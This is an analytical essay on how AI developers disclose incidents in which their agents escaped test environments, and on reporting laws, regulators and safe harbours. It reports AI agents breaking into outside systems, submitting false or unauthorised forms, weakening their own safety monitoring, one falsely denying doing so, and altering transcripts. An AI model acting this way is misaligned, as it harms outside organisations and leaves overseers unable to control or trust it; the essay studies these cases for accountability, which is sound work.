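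That an incident resembles an earlier one is a weak reason to leave it out, because the resemblance can be informative. In the Hugging Face incident, agents had set up a message board inside OpenAI's own systems. A reader who knew only about that board might have blamed one badly designed test environment. Another board, which agents set up on a stranger's website, gives developers a reason to look for a habit that the agents carry between environments.

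After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. Silence is easier to interpret after a direct question, because the company can no longer assume the omission went unnoticed. But lawyers often advise companies to say nothing during an investigation, so a refusal doesn't prove there was something to report.

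The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when. A timely report to the Commission would make the public silence easier to defend, since at least one regulator could have acted on the information.

### Gemini, and Claude on government websites

The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during tests. Google confirmed this after a newspaper asked about it, so a comparison based only on companies' own announcements would have missed the Gemini incidents.

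Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, discloses a different set of cases, in which Claude took actions on real websites. In some cases Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. In others it got around a restriction to reach data, or ran commands on somebody else's server. Federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

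One of the forms was for tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the city's police a false tip in July. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little time, but the police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The police have a point, even though the harm was small. A detective who followed up a false tip in August would not have known that a machine had written it. Only Anthropic could have told the police, and the information was most useful before anyone acted on the tip.

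Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It acknowledged giving less detail for the same reason. The security argument is strong where Claude exploited a flaw that others could exploit too, but weaker for a form that anyone can fill in. An agency may still have good reasons to ask for privacy in that case.

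### A misconfigured test and the models' own conduct

Anthropic's most detailed disclosure concerns four break-ins during cybersecurity tests. The company disclosed three on 30 July and the fourth on 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The same outside partner had built all four tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet.

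Anthropic also judged that the models had misbehaved by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

Anthropic had already separated these causes on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It identified a failure of operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning, which means reaching the conclusion that suits the task, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, so they were known hazards when the partner's tests went online.

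In the models' defence, their instructions were wrong, and someone who is told that a fire is a drill may reasonably ignore some smoke. But an agent can usually stop and ask, and a needless pause usually does little harm. If breaking into a real company would do 100 times as much harm as a needless pause, the agent should pause whenever it thinks there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the company is real, even if it still thinks its instructions are probably correct.

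Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent). With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 11 and 35 per cent.

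Misconfiguration cannot explain those nine runs. The result resembles the missing fact in the earlier worked example, where an agent also left its environment in correctly configured runs. However, the institute's test differed from the other four in more than its network settings. Internet access alone is also a poor explanation, because the model had no such effect in 34 of the 43 runs. Access made the effect possible, and the model's own tendencies influenced whether it occurred.

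The institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in these tests, and Anthropic has suspended live access in all its internal evaluations. Both measures protect outsiders during testing, but customers routinely connect Claude to the internet. This conduct should be less common in ordinary use, because Anthropic had switched off its released models' safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic still has to correct the conduct through training or those safeguards, since it cannot take its customers offline.

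Anthropic's account of the four break-ins covers much of the eight-item list. It describes the kind of instructions Claude received, the faulty environment and the missing safeguards. For the fourth break-in, it also gives the month and identifies the model as an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. But "operational security" is a broad label for human decisions, and another developer would want to know who accepted the partner's assurance that the test was offline and whether anyone checked it.

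Anthropic's criticism of the models is fairly credible, even though a company's assessment of its own product is normally a reason for doubt, because blaming the misconfiguration alone would have suited Anthropic better. The finding that the models concealed nothing is more convenient for the company, so it needs outside confirmation more.

### What searches of old logs add to the count

Anthropic found the three break-ins it announced in July by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. Because Anthropic wanted to publish quickly, it had AI agents search the transcripts, and they missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found those transcripts in August and discovered the January break-in among them.

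Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four break-ins and no others as severe.

Finding all four again is a useful but small check, because a method that caught only 70 per cent of break-ins would still find all four about a quarter of the time. The people who designed the search also knew about those four cases. A break-in that left no obvious sign of internet access would never have reached the second stage.

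Anthropic limited its September statement to cases "of similar or worse severity". A month later it disclosed the less serious website cases. The statement could still be true, but a reader who remembered it as "no other incidents" would have been surprised.

The count of known break-ins rose from three to four because Anthropic had learned since July of a case that was more than half a year old. OpenAI's numbers rose in a similar way when it found the Australian cases during a review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by 16 October, most of them from May or June. An increase in disclosures in September is therefore weak evidence of how agents behaved that month.

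Delays in searching logs can also make recent months look safer than they were. Suppose a company takes two months to search each month's transcripts. In August its list will include incidents from June but none from July, even if July was worse. Readers can avoid this mistake if the company lists incidents by the date they happened and states which months it has searched.

Readers also need to know what kind of transcripts Anthropic searched. One search found three break-ins in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, while a wider search found four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million. The wider search makes Claude look roughly 2,500 times safer, even though it found more incidents, because it included huge numbers of transcripts in which a break-in was unlikely or impossible. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) puts the two numbers together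 in its headline, where readers could easily take them for a rate. In the AI Security Institute's test, the corresponding figure was about one run in five. All of these figures are correct, but only the institute's comes close to measuring how often a model will misbehave when it has both the task and the opportunity.

A rising count can mean that agents are behaving worse or that detection has improved. To tell which, an outsider would need the same search applied to equal numbers of similar runs from different months. If that search found more incidents in July's transcripts than in January's, better detection could not explain the increase.

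### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic's staff found the missed transcripts while assembling material for METR, so outside scrutiny had improved the count before METR published anything. A company searching for its own purposes may stop once it can explain what went wrong, but to give an outsider a complete set, it has to work out what belongs in it.

Anthropic said on 31 August that it was planning an independent review with METR, and announced on 9 September that it had signed an agreement. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

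When the findings come out, the terms of access will matter as much as the conclusions. Readers will want to know whether Anthropic, like OpenAI, could set the dates and remove non-public information, and whether METR could examine the training that produced the models' conduct or only the transcripts. They will also want to know whether METR tested whether its material was complete, as the researchers at OpenAI did with the message board.

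On 4 August, the AI Security Institute gave an outside account of the incident in its own tests. It had run the tests itself, so it did not have to wait for Anthropic to hand over the transcripts. A further independent report came out on 23 October, alongside Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic examined one transcript in depth and dealt with the other eight separately, so readers do not have to judge all nine by the most dramatic one.

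However, the institute's own testing policy was one of the contributing factors, because it had decided to connect the model to the internet. The institute can investigate Claude's behaviour with some independence, but somebody else would be better placed to judge whether that policy was sensible.

### Unknown, withheld or not looked for

On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), reported that OpenAI thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

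OpenAI may not be able to explain why its agents weakened the monitoring, however open it is. But it should be able to establish roughly when its staff learned about the wiki, the date missing from the wiki statement, by asking people who were there and searching messages.

| Missing fact | Its status | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Why OpenAI's agents weakened its monitoring | Unknown to OpenAI, which said so | More tests of the same model |
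| Which organisations' websites Claude misused | Withheld by Anthropic, which said so and gave reasons | Confidential access for an investigator |
| When OpenAI learned about the wiki | Missing from OpenAI's statement, without a stated reason | A date |
| The January break-in, as of July | Anthropic had not searched those transcripts | A wider search |

OpenAI's admission that it does not know the cause is useful to other developers. If OpenAI had said that over-persistence was the cause, those developers might have trained their agents to give up sooner and left their monitoring unchanged. It is safer to put monitoring controls where agents cannot change them, because that works whether or not the explanation is correct.

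But a company that would rather not answer can also say "we don't know". Readers can better judge that claim if the company lists the explanations it considered and the tests it ran. For the weakened monitoring, OpenAI could repeat the tasks with an explicit instruction to leave the monitoring alone. Misunderstanding would become the more likely explanation if the agents then complied, and much less likely if they still interfered.

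When companies disclose incidents, they most often leave out the searches they have not made. In July, Anthropic could not have listed the January break-in as unknown or withheld, because nobody there had found it. But it described its count as the result of a particular scan, which left room for the correction in September. If it had said simply that there had been three break-ins, that statement would have become false.

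### When to tell others

OpenAI waited to tell Australia because it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. This approach has clear merit, because recipients may spend days acting on a first account that turns out to be wrong. Services Australia analysts worked overnight to check an email that OpenAI had spent a month preparing. Anthropic's scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts and led to four confirmed serious incidents. If a company sent agencies every suspicious log entry as soon as a scan flagged it, they would soon stop reading its messages.

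Anthropic's speed also made its July announcement less accurate, because the quick search behind it missed a case. A slower search might have found all four cases the first time, but the people affected by the other three would have waited longer for a public account.

Early notice matters most to the organisation that the agent entered, because it can close the security hole, change passwords and save its logs before they expire. If Services Australia had kept the relevant logs for 60 days, a warning on 12 August would have arrived in time to save them, and the email of 10 September would have been more than three weeks too late. OpenAI could have told the agency in August which page its agent had used, and on what date, without understanding why. OpenAI has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

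A company can send an early notice privately to the affected organisation, and to the national cybersecurity agency if the victim is part of the government. The notice can give the facts known so far and a date for the next update. It should state plainly that an agent has been inside the system, and the company should telephone if nobody replies within a day. The company can later correct any errors in the notice, such as a mistake about credentials. Fuller public accounts can wait for repairs, but they should include the original dates so that readers can see how long the company waited.

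On 16 September OpenAI introduced a voluntary policy for reporting future cases of model misalignment. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* explains which cases the company will report and what each report will include. OpenAI released it with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, write that the policy has targets of six and 12 days.

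The value of such targets depends on when the count starts. A deadline of twelve calendar days from the Medicare breach would have expired on 1 July, long before OpenAI noticed the breach. Counted from OpenAI's internal record of 12 August, it would have expired on 24 August, 17 days before the email. If the count started only once OpenAI had finished its investigation and classified the case, the company could have met the target without telling Australia any sooner than it did.

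Nobody outside OpenAI can enforce its voluntary targets. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that American transparency laws would not have covered these events, and argued for extending the laws. OpenAI has also signed a European code with reporting deadlines, but Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the deadlines do not apply to an event like the one on the wiki.

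## Reporting laws, public databases and company filings

OpenAI decides which cases its voluntary targets cover and can change the targets at any time. A law can take those decisions away from a company, but only for incidents that meet the law's reporting threshold. California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced AI models to report some incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will do the same from January 2027. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no breakout by an AI agent has clearly met the threshold in these laws so far, and no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts.

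### What companies must report

The three states use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four kinds of event:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury.
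- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to produce such deception, and only if it shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

Under SB 53, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Only the clause on models that deceive their developers can apply before anyone has suffered harm.

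In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. It defines these as incidents that result in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds fixed deadlines for these reports. OpenAI has signed the code.

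In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for advanced AI. The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. The definition does not require harm to outsiders.

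*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's October disclosures. A Claude model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. The incident fits the agencies' definition well but falls far below the states' threshold.

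| | California | New York and Illinois | EU AI Act and code | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Critical safety incident | The same | Serious incident | Control incident |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", which the code turns into 2 to 15 days | None that binds |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | State authorities | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Affected parties, the government and the public |
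| Contents | A date and a short description | Much the same | Events, harm and response, with a root-cause analysis later | Evidence, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report |
| Near misses | Only some cases of deception | The same | Not reportable alone, but later reports cover related patterns | Included |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from the public records law | Some limits on what states may share | EU rules protect trade secrets | The company decides what to share |

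New York and Illinois give companies less time to report incidents than California does, but the shorter deadlines don't affect incidents that fall below the reporting threshold.

The European Union has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on those rules does not cover general-purpose models. The law firm Freshfields explains that companies must report serious incidents involving high-risk systems within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and disruption of infrastructure, and may send an incomplete report first. They must also investigate, but must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. Requiring this notice would be useful for AI agents too, since a company that retrains or deletes a model after an incident may destroy the best evidence of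 why it happened.

### Which rules ask for causes

State laws mostly require developers to give notice of an incident. A report under California's SB 53 must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. A developer could meet these requirements in a paragraph without explaining why the model behaved as it did or what managers had known.

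The European code of practice goes much further. The first report covers the chain of events, the harm, the model involved and the company's response. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The later reports add a root-cause analysis, which covers the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them, any safeguards that failed, and patterns such as related near misses.

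Sidhu and colleagues describe the same staged approach in the Commission's reporting templates. In the first report, a company describes what went wrong and the likely cause, and it can leave the definite causes to the final report. They also point out that the templates do not define an incident's "end date", so a company might give the day it fixed its system even if the people affected were still dealing with the harm.

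Even the code's root-cause analysis concentrates on the model. A company could describe the outputs, inputs and failed filters in detail without saying who approved a test or ignored a warning. The phrase "factors that contributed" could cover those decisions, but it is vague enough that a company could leave them out.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend stronger practices here. Besides root-cause analysis and tamper-resistant logs, the agencies ask companies to check and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 7 July after repairing one weakness, and agents were on the internet again within about a day. Under the recommended practices, staff would first have had to test whether the agents could still get out some other way.

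The most detailed requests for information about the causes of incidents are in documents that companies don't have to follow. The AI Act is binding, but its requirement, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, is only for "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures".

### The Hugging Face attack under each rule

Soon after OpenAI disclosed its role, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined whether the attack met the states' definition. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception clause could apply.

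That clause has three parts. One requires that the model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable, because the agents had bypassed restrictions but nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. The case became stronger in August, when METR reported that agents had altered transcripts, although OpenAI maintains that the tampering it observed did not affect its monitoring.

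The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to produce it. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the attack probably meets this condition.

Finally, the deception must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that an AI carries out without meaningful human oversight, but the attack would have to provide evidence about the chance of an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest requirement to meet.

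A developer has to report only if all three parts apply, so the threshold is higher than any one part suggests. If a company's lawyer thought each part was 70 per cent likely to apply, independently of the others, the chance that all three applied would be only 34 per cent. The lawyer could honestly advise that a report was probably unnecessary.

The company may also need to investigate before it can tell whether the agents used deception or raised the risk of a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law should not require a company to have this information before reporting, because incident reports are supposed to produce it.

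The European threshold is also disputed. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Whether that amounts to serious harm to property is debatable. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably does not cover the attack. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) think, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, that this attack was reportable but that future ones may not be.

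| Event in 2026 | States' definition | EU AI Act | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: an agent reaches the internet without permission | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Probably an incident |
| 5 July: staff find agents in control of an internal service | Doubtful | Doubtful | An incident |
| 11 to 13 July: agents break into Hugging Face | Doubtful | Disputed | An incident |

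The reporting threshold determines whether and when outsiders learn of an incident. If a law had combined the agencies' definition with New York's 72-hour deadline, and OpenAI had recognised the alert of 27 June as an incident, its report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before agents broke into Hugging Face. A regulator might have asked why the run was still going, or it might have filed the report and done nothing. OpenAI's on-call staff might also not have classified the alert as an incident.

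### The AI Office's inquiry

Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them privately before the public heard, according to a report carried by Euronext. The code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files on 20 July and announced its role the next day, so it gave notice well within that limit.

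Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. Summarising that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) writes that both had voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Her outlet had not independently verified this.

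The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of model use, but she did not name the companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, three weeks after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. These requests went to providers of the most advanced models worldwide, so receiving one does not show that a company is under suspicion.

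The AI Office does not appear to have announced any result by early December. It reportedly considered the documents insufficient, which is a much weaker finding than a breach of the law, because a company can answer every question on a form and still leave an investigator with more to ask.

The AI Office can compel companies to answer its questions, which METR could not do. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can demand access to a model, including its source code, and that companies face fines for incomplete or misleading information. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. METR's researchers, by contrast, never got to run the main model behind the attack.

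Those powers may not extend to a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development of models that a company has not put on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in the real world, but MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a test environment meant to be sealed. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never released, so the exemption might cover them. The rest ran on a model already on sale, and OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the Act did not apply to them. An investigation that covered only those agents would miss most of what happened.

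Two smaller cases show how uncertain companies' duties still are. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI sent the AI Office no formal report on the "RubyGems" security incident, although the two were in contact about it. Euractiv notes that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI did file a report about the German wiki. In The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier says such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the planned measures. Reporting also depends on someone noticing the incident, and outside researchers were the ones who discovered the agents' activity on the wiki.

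### Press reports and the AI Incident Database

Most reports to regulators stay confidential. California will publish an annual summary from 2027, but only with anonymised and combined figures. People researching individual AI failures therefore depend heavily on public collections such as the AI Incident Database, whose editors rely mostly on news stories.

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 incidents in the database and 4,743 related reports. They accept the criticism that news coverage seldom reveals enough about technical causes for engineers to prevent a repeat. If a shop's chatbot promises a customer a refund that the shop does not offer, a journalist can quote the conversation but usually cannot find out whether the chatbot read an outdated page or invented the policy. Updating the shop's website would fix the first problem but not the second.

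Instead, Richards and her colleagues used the database to study how companies, governments and the public respond to failures. They found that being able to identify a responsible party does not necessarily lead to more accountability. The response depended heavily on who had built the system, who was harmed and how badly. News stories are much better evidence for this question, because apologies, lawsuits and new rules are usually public.

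The database is a poor guide to how often different failures occur. Suppose that in one year there are 40 crashes involving automated cars and 1,000 wrongly refused loans. If journalists cover half the crashes but only 1 per cent of the refusals, the database will contain 20 crashes and 10 refusals. Crashes will look twice as common as refusals, although refusals are actually 25 times as common. Most people who are wrongly refused a loan never learn that software was responsible, so they can't report the error to a journalist.

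Classification is also patchy. Sidhu and colleagues note that the database hosts several classification schemes, but that nobody has applied any of them to every case. One scheme lets editors mark a technical cause as "known" or "potential", which is sensible when evidence is thin. Wei and Heim note that most of the top contributors come from civil society. They think a database needs support from industry and government to contribute much to learning. They found that eight of the nine safety-critical industries they examined had reporting systems beyond independent databases.

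### What companies tell their investors

Listed companies also publish regular reports for investors and can be sued if those reports mislead. In principle, this makes securities filings a good place to look for incidents that a company would rather not publicise.

A filing may contain only a general warning that AI products can produce errors. Investors cannot tell from this whether any errors have already happened.

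A company can legally leave an AI incident out of its filings. American securities law requires companies to disclose material information, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. If a company with $100 billion in annual revenue spends $10 million dealing with an AI failure, the cost is 0.01 per cent of its revenue. A failure could seriously harm someone without noticeably affecting the share price.

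A separate American rule, in force since late 2023, requires listed companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. They must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business, but may leave out technical details that would hamper their response. Investors can get a reasonable idea of the cost from these disclosures, but other developers would not learn what to change in their own tests.

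Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so it now has to consider these rules too. Its public accounts of the summer's break-ins contain far more about causes than investors normally receive, and securities law alone probably would not have required the company to publish them.

### When a frank report becomes evidence

A useful incident report states what failed, when staff found out and which warnings they had received. Hoefer points out that these facts are just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to prove what a company knew. A company that follows the federal practices closely may therefore produce the best evidence against itself.

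An incident report can create legal risk for a company even if it is kept from the public. California exempts these reports from its public records law, so journalists cannot use that law to obtain them, but a court may still order the company to hand over its own copy in a lawsuit. The European Commission has stated that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the facts in the report can still count against the company.

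Small fines may not be enough to make companies report incidents frankly. Suppose a company faces a $200 million lawsuit and expects a frank report to raise its chance of losing from 10 to 20 per cent. The report would cost it an extra $20 million on average. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the company would save money by staying silent even if it were certain to be caught. If its worldwide turnover were $20 billion, its maximum fine under the AI Act would be $600 million. A 5 per cent chance of that fine would cost it $30 million on average, so the frank report would be cheaper.

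These figures leave out the damage to a company when people discover it concealed something. Cruise's fines were small, but it lost its permits to run driverless cars in California. A company's lawyers may still give more weight to the lawsuit because they can foresee it.

The risk of criminal charges is probably lower than the risk of civil claims. Fischer and Presta explain that the main American anti-hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission. When an AI agent acts without instructions, prosecutors may be unable to identify anyone who had that intention. Negligence claims do not require proof of intent, and a record of earlier warnings could be central to them.

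### Confidential channels and an investigation board

Hoefer writes that GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recommends extending reporting to near misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports. Near misses are a promising place to start because they have no victim who might sue. But the reports would need lasting legal protection. If an agent got onto the internet in May and broke into another company's systems in July, that company's lawyers could use the May report to show that the developer had known about the danger.

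Aviation separates learning from accountability by sending pilots' reports to NASA, and Wei and Heim recommend the same separation for AI. NIST, NSA and CISA have opened channels for sharing information on AI incidents and near misses. The White House's AI task force has put an official in charge of designing a reporting process. The task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, but this statement did not create a clear legal duty. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing and evidence collection among the areas that still need work.

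Anonymous reporting will be harder to arrange in AI than in aviation, because only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, while there are many thousands of pilots. Anyone who read a report about 1,200 agents attacking a software platform would know that it came from OpenAI, even without a name on it. A reporting channel would have to protect the contents of a report as well as the sender's name, perhaps by letting other developers read the report under a promise of confidentiality.

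Sidhu and colleagues want researchers to settle the purpose of incident reports before deciding what the reports must contain. A report meant to flag cases for investigation can be short, while one meant to explain causes needs much more technical detail. They note that requiring reports of every near miss would add work for companies and authorities. But a failure that looks trivial alone may matter a great deal if it happens thousands of times. They offer their monitoring guidelines and reporting template as a start, but AI still has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses.

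Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to keep reporting manageable. If an urgent report would distract staff from containing the incident, a company could send a simple notice first and a full account later. It could report less urgent cases periodically, some in anonymised, combined form. They also want authorities to have investigative powers, because nobody can anticipate every question a new kind of incident will raise.

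An independent investigation board could use such powers. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a paper from the European policy think tank cep, points out that aviation investigators cover test flights as well as normal operations. An AI board with the same remit could have examined OpenAI's test whether or not the model was on the market. The paper also observes that what the public currently knows about the attack depends on what two companies are willing to disclose.

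The EU's AI Office has some of the powers an investigation board would need, but it also enforces the rules and can impose fines. Engineers may speak less openly to an official whose colleagues could use their answers against their employer. The AI Office would also be badly placed to judge whether its own rules or slow response had contributed to an incident. The United States avoids both problems in aviation by keeping its accident investigator, the NTSB, separate from its regulator, the FAA. A new board would need to recruit people who can read transcripts and examine training. Most of them now work for the companies it would investigate or depend on those companies for access.

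### Would a safe harbour protect negligence?

A safe harbour addresses the fear of lawsuits by promising that a report will not be used against whoever made it, or only in limited ways. In the earlier example, it would remove the extra $20 million that the company expected a frank report to cost. Even a $1 million fine might then make reporting worthwhile.

The safe harbour reduces the company's expected payout by $20 million, but it reduces the victim's expected compensation by the same amount. Without the safe harbour, the report would have raised the victim's chance of winning $200 million from 10 to 20 per cent. If the company had been careless, it would keep money that it should have paid. Other companies might then spend less on prevention, because they could limit the cost of a preventable incident by reporting it.

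Aviation's rules give pilots no immunity for accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and they let courts use the NTSB's facts but not its conclusions. An AI law could similarly protect a company's analysis and its ideas for improvement, while giving victims access to the logs, the dates and information about the damage. The company could lose this protection if it reported late or left out facts it knew.

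This division would work well for an engineer's opinion that the training had rewarded the wrong behaviour, but less well for human decisions, where OpenAI's technical report was weakest. The date a manager read a warning is a fact, but it may also be the most damaging item in the file. Legal protection for that date could shield negligence, but without protection the company would have as much reason as before to leave it out.

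For facts of this kind, a duty to answer investigators would probably work better than immunity for the company. Lawmakers could still protect individual engineers from dismissal for answering truthfully, without taking anything away from the victim. SB 53 already protects some employees who report serious dangers, and the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. Neither would help an investigator who didn't know which engineer to ask, so the company should also have to identify everyone who received the warning.
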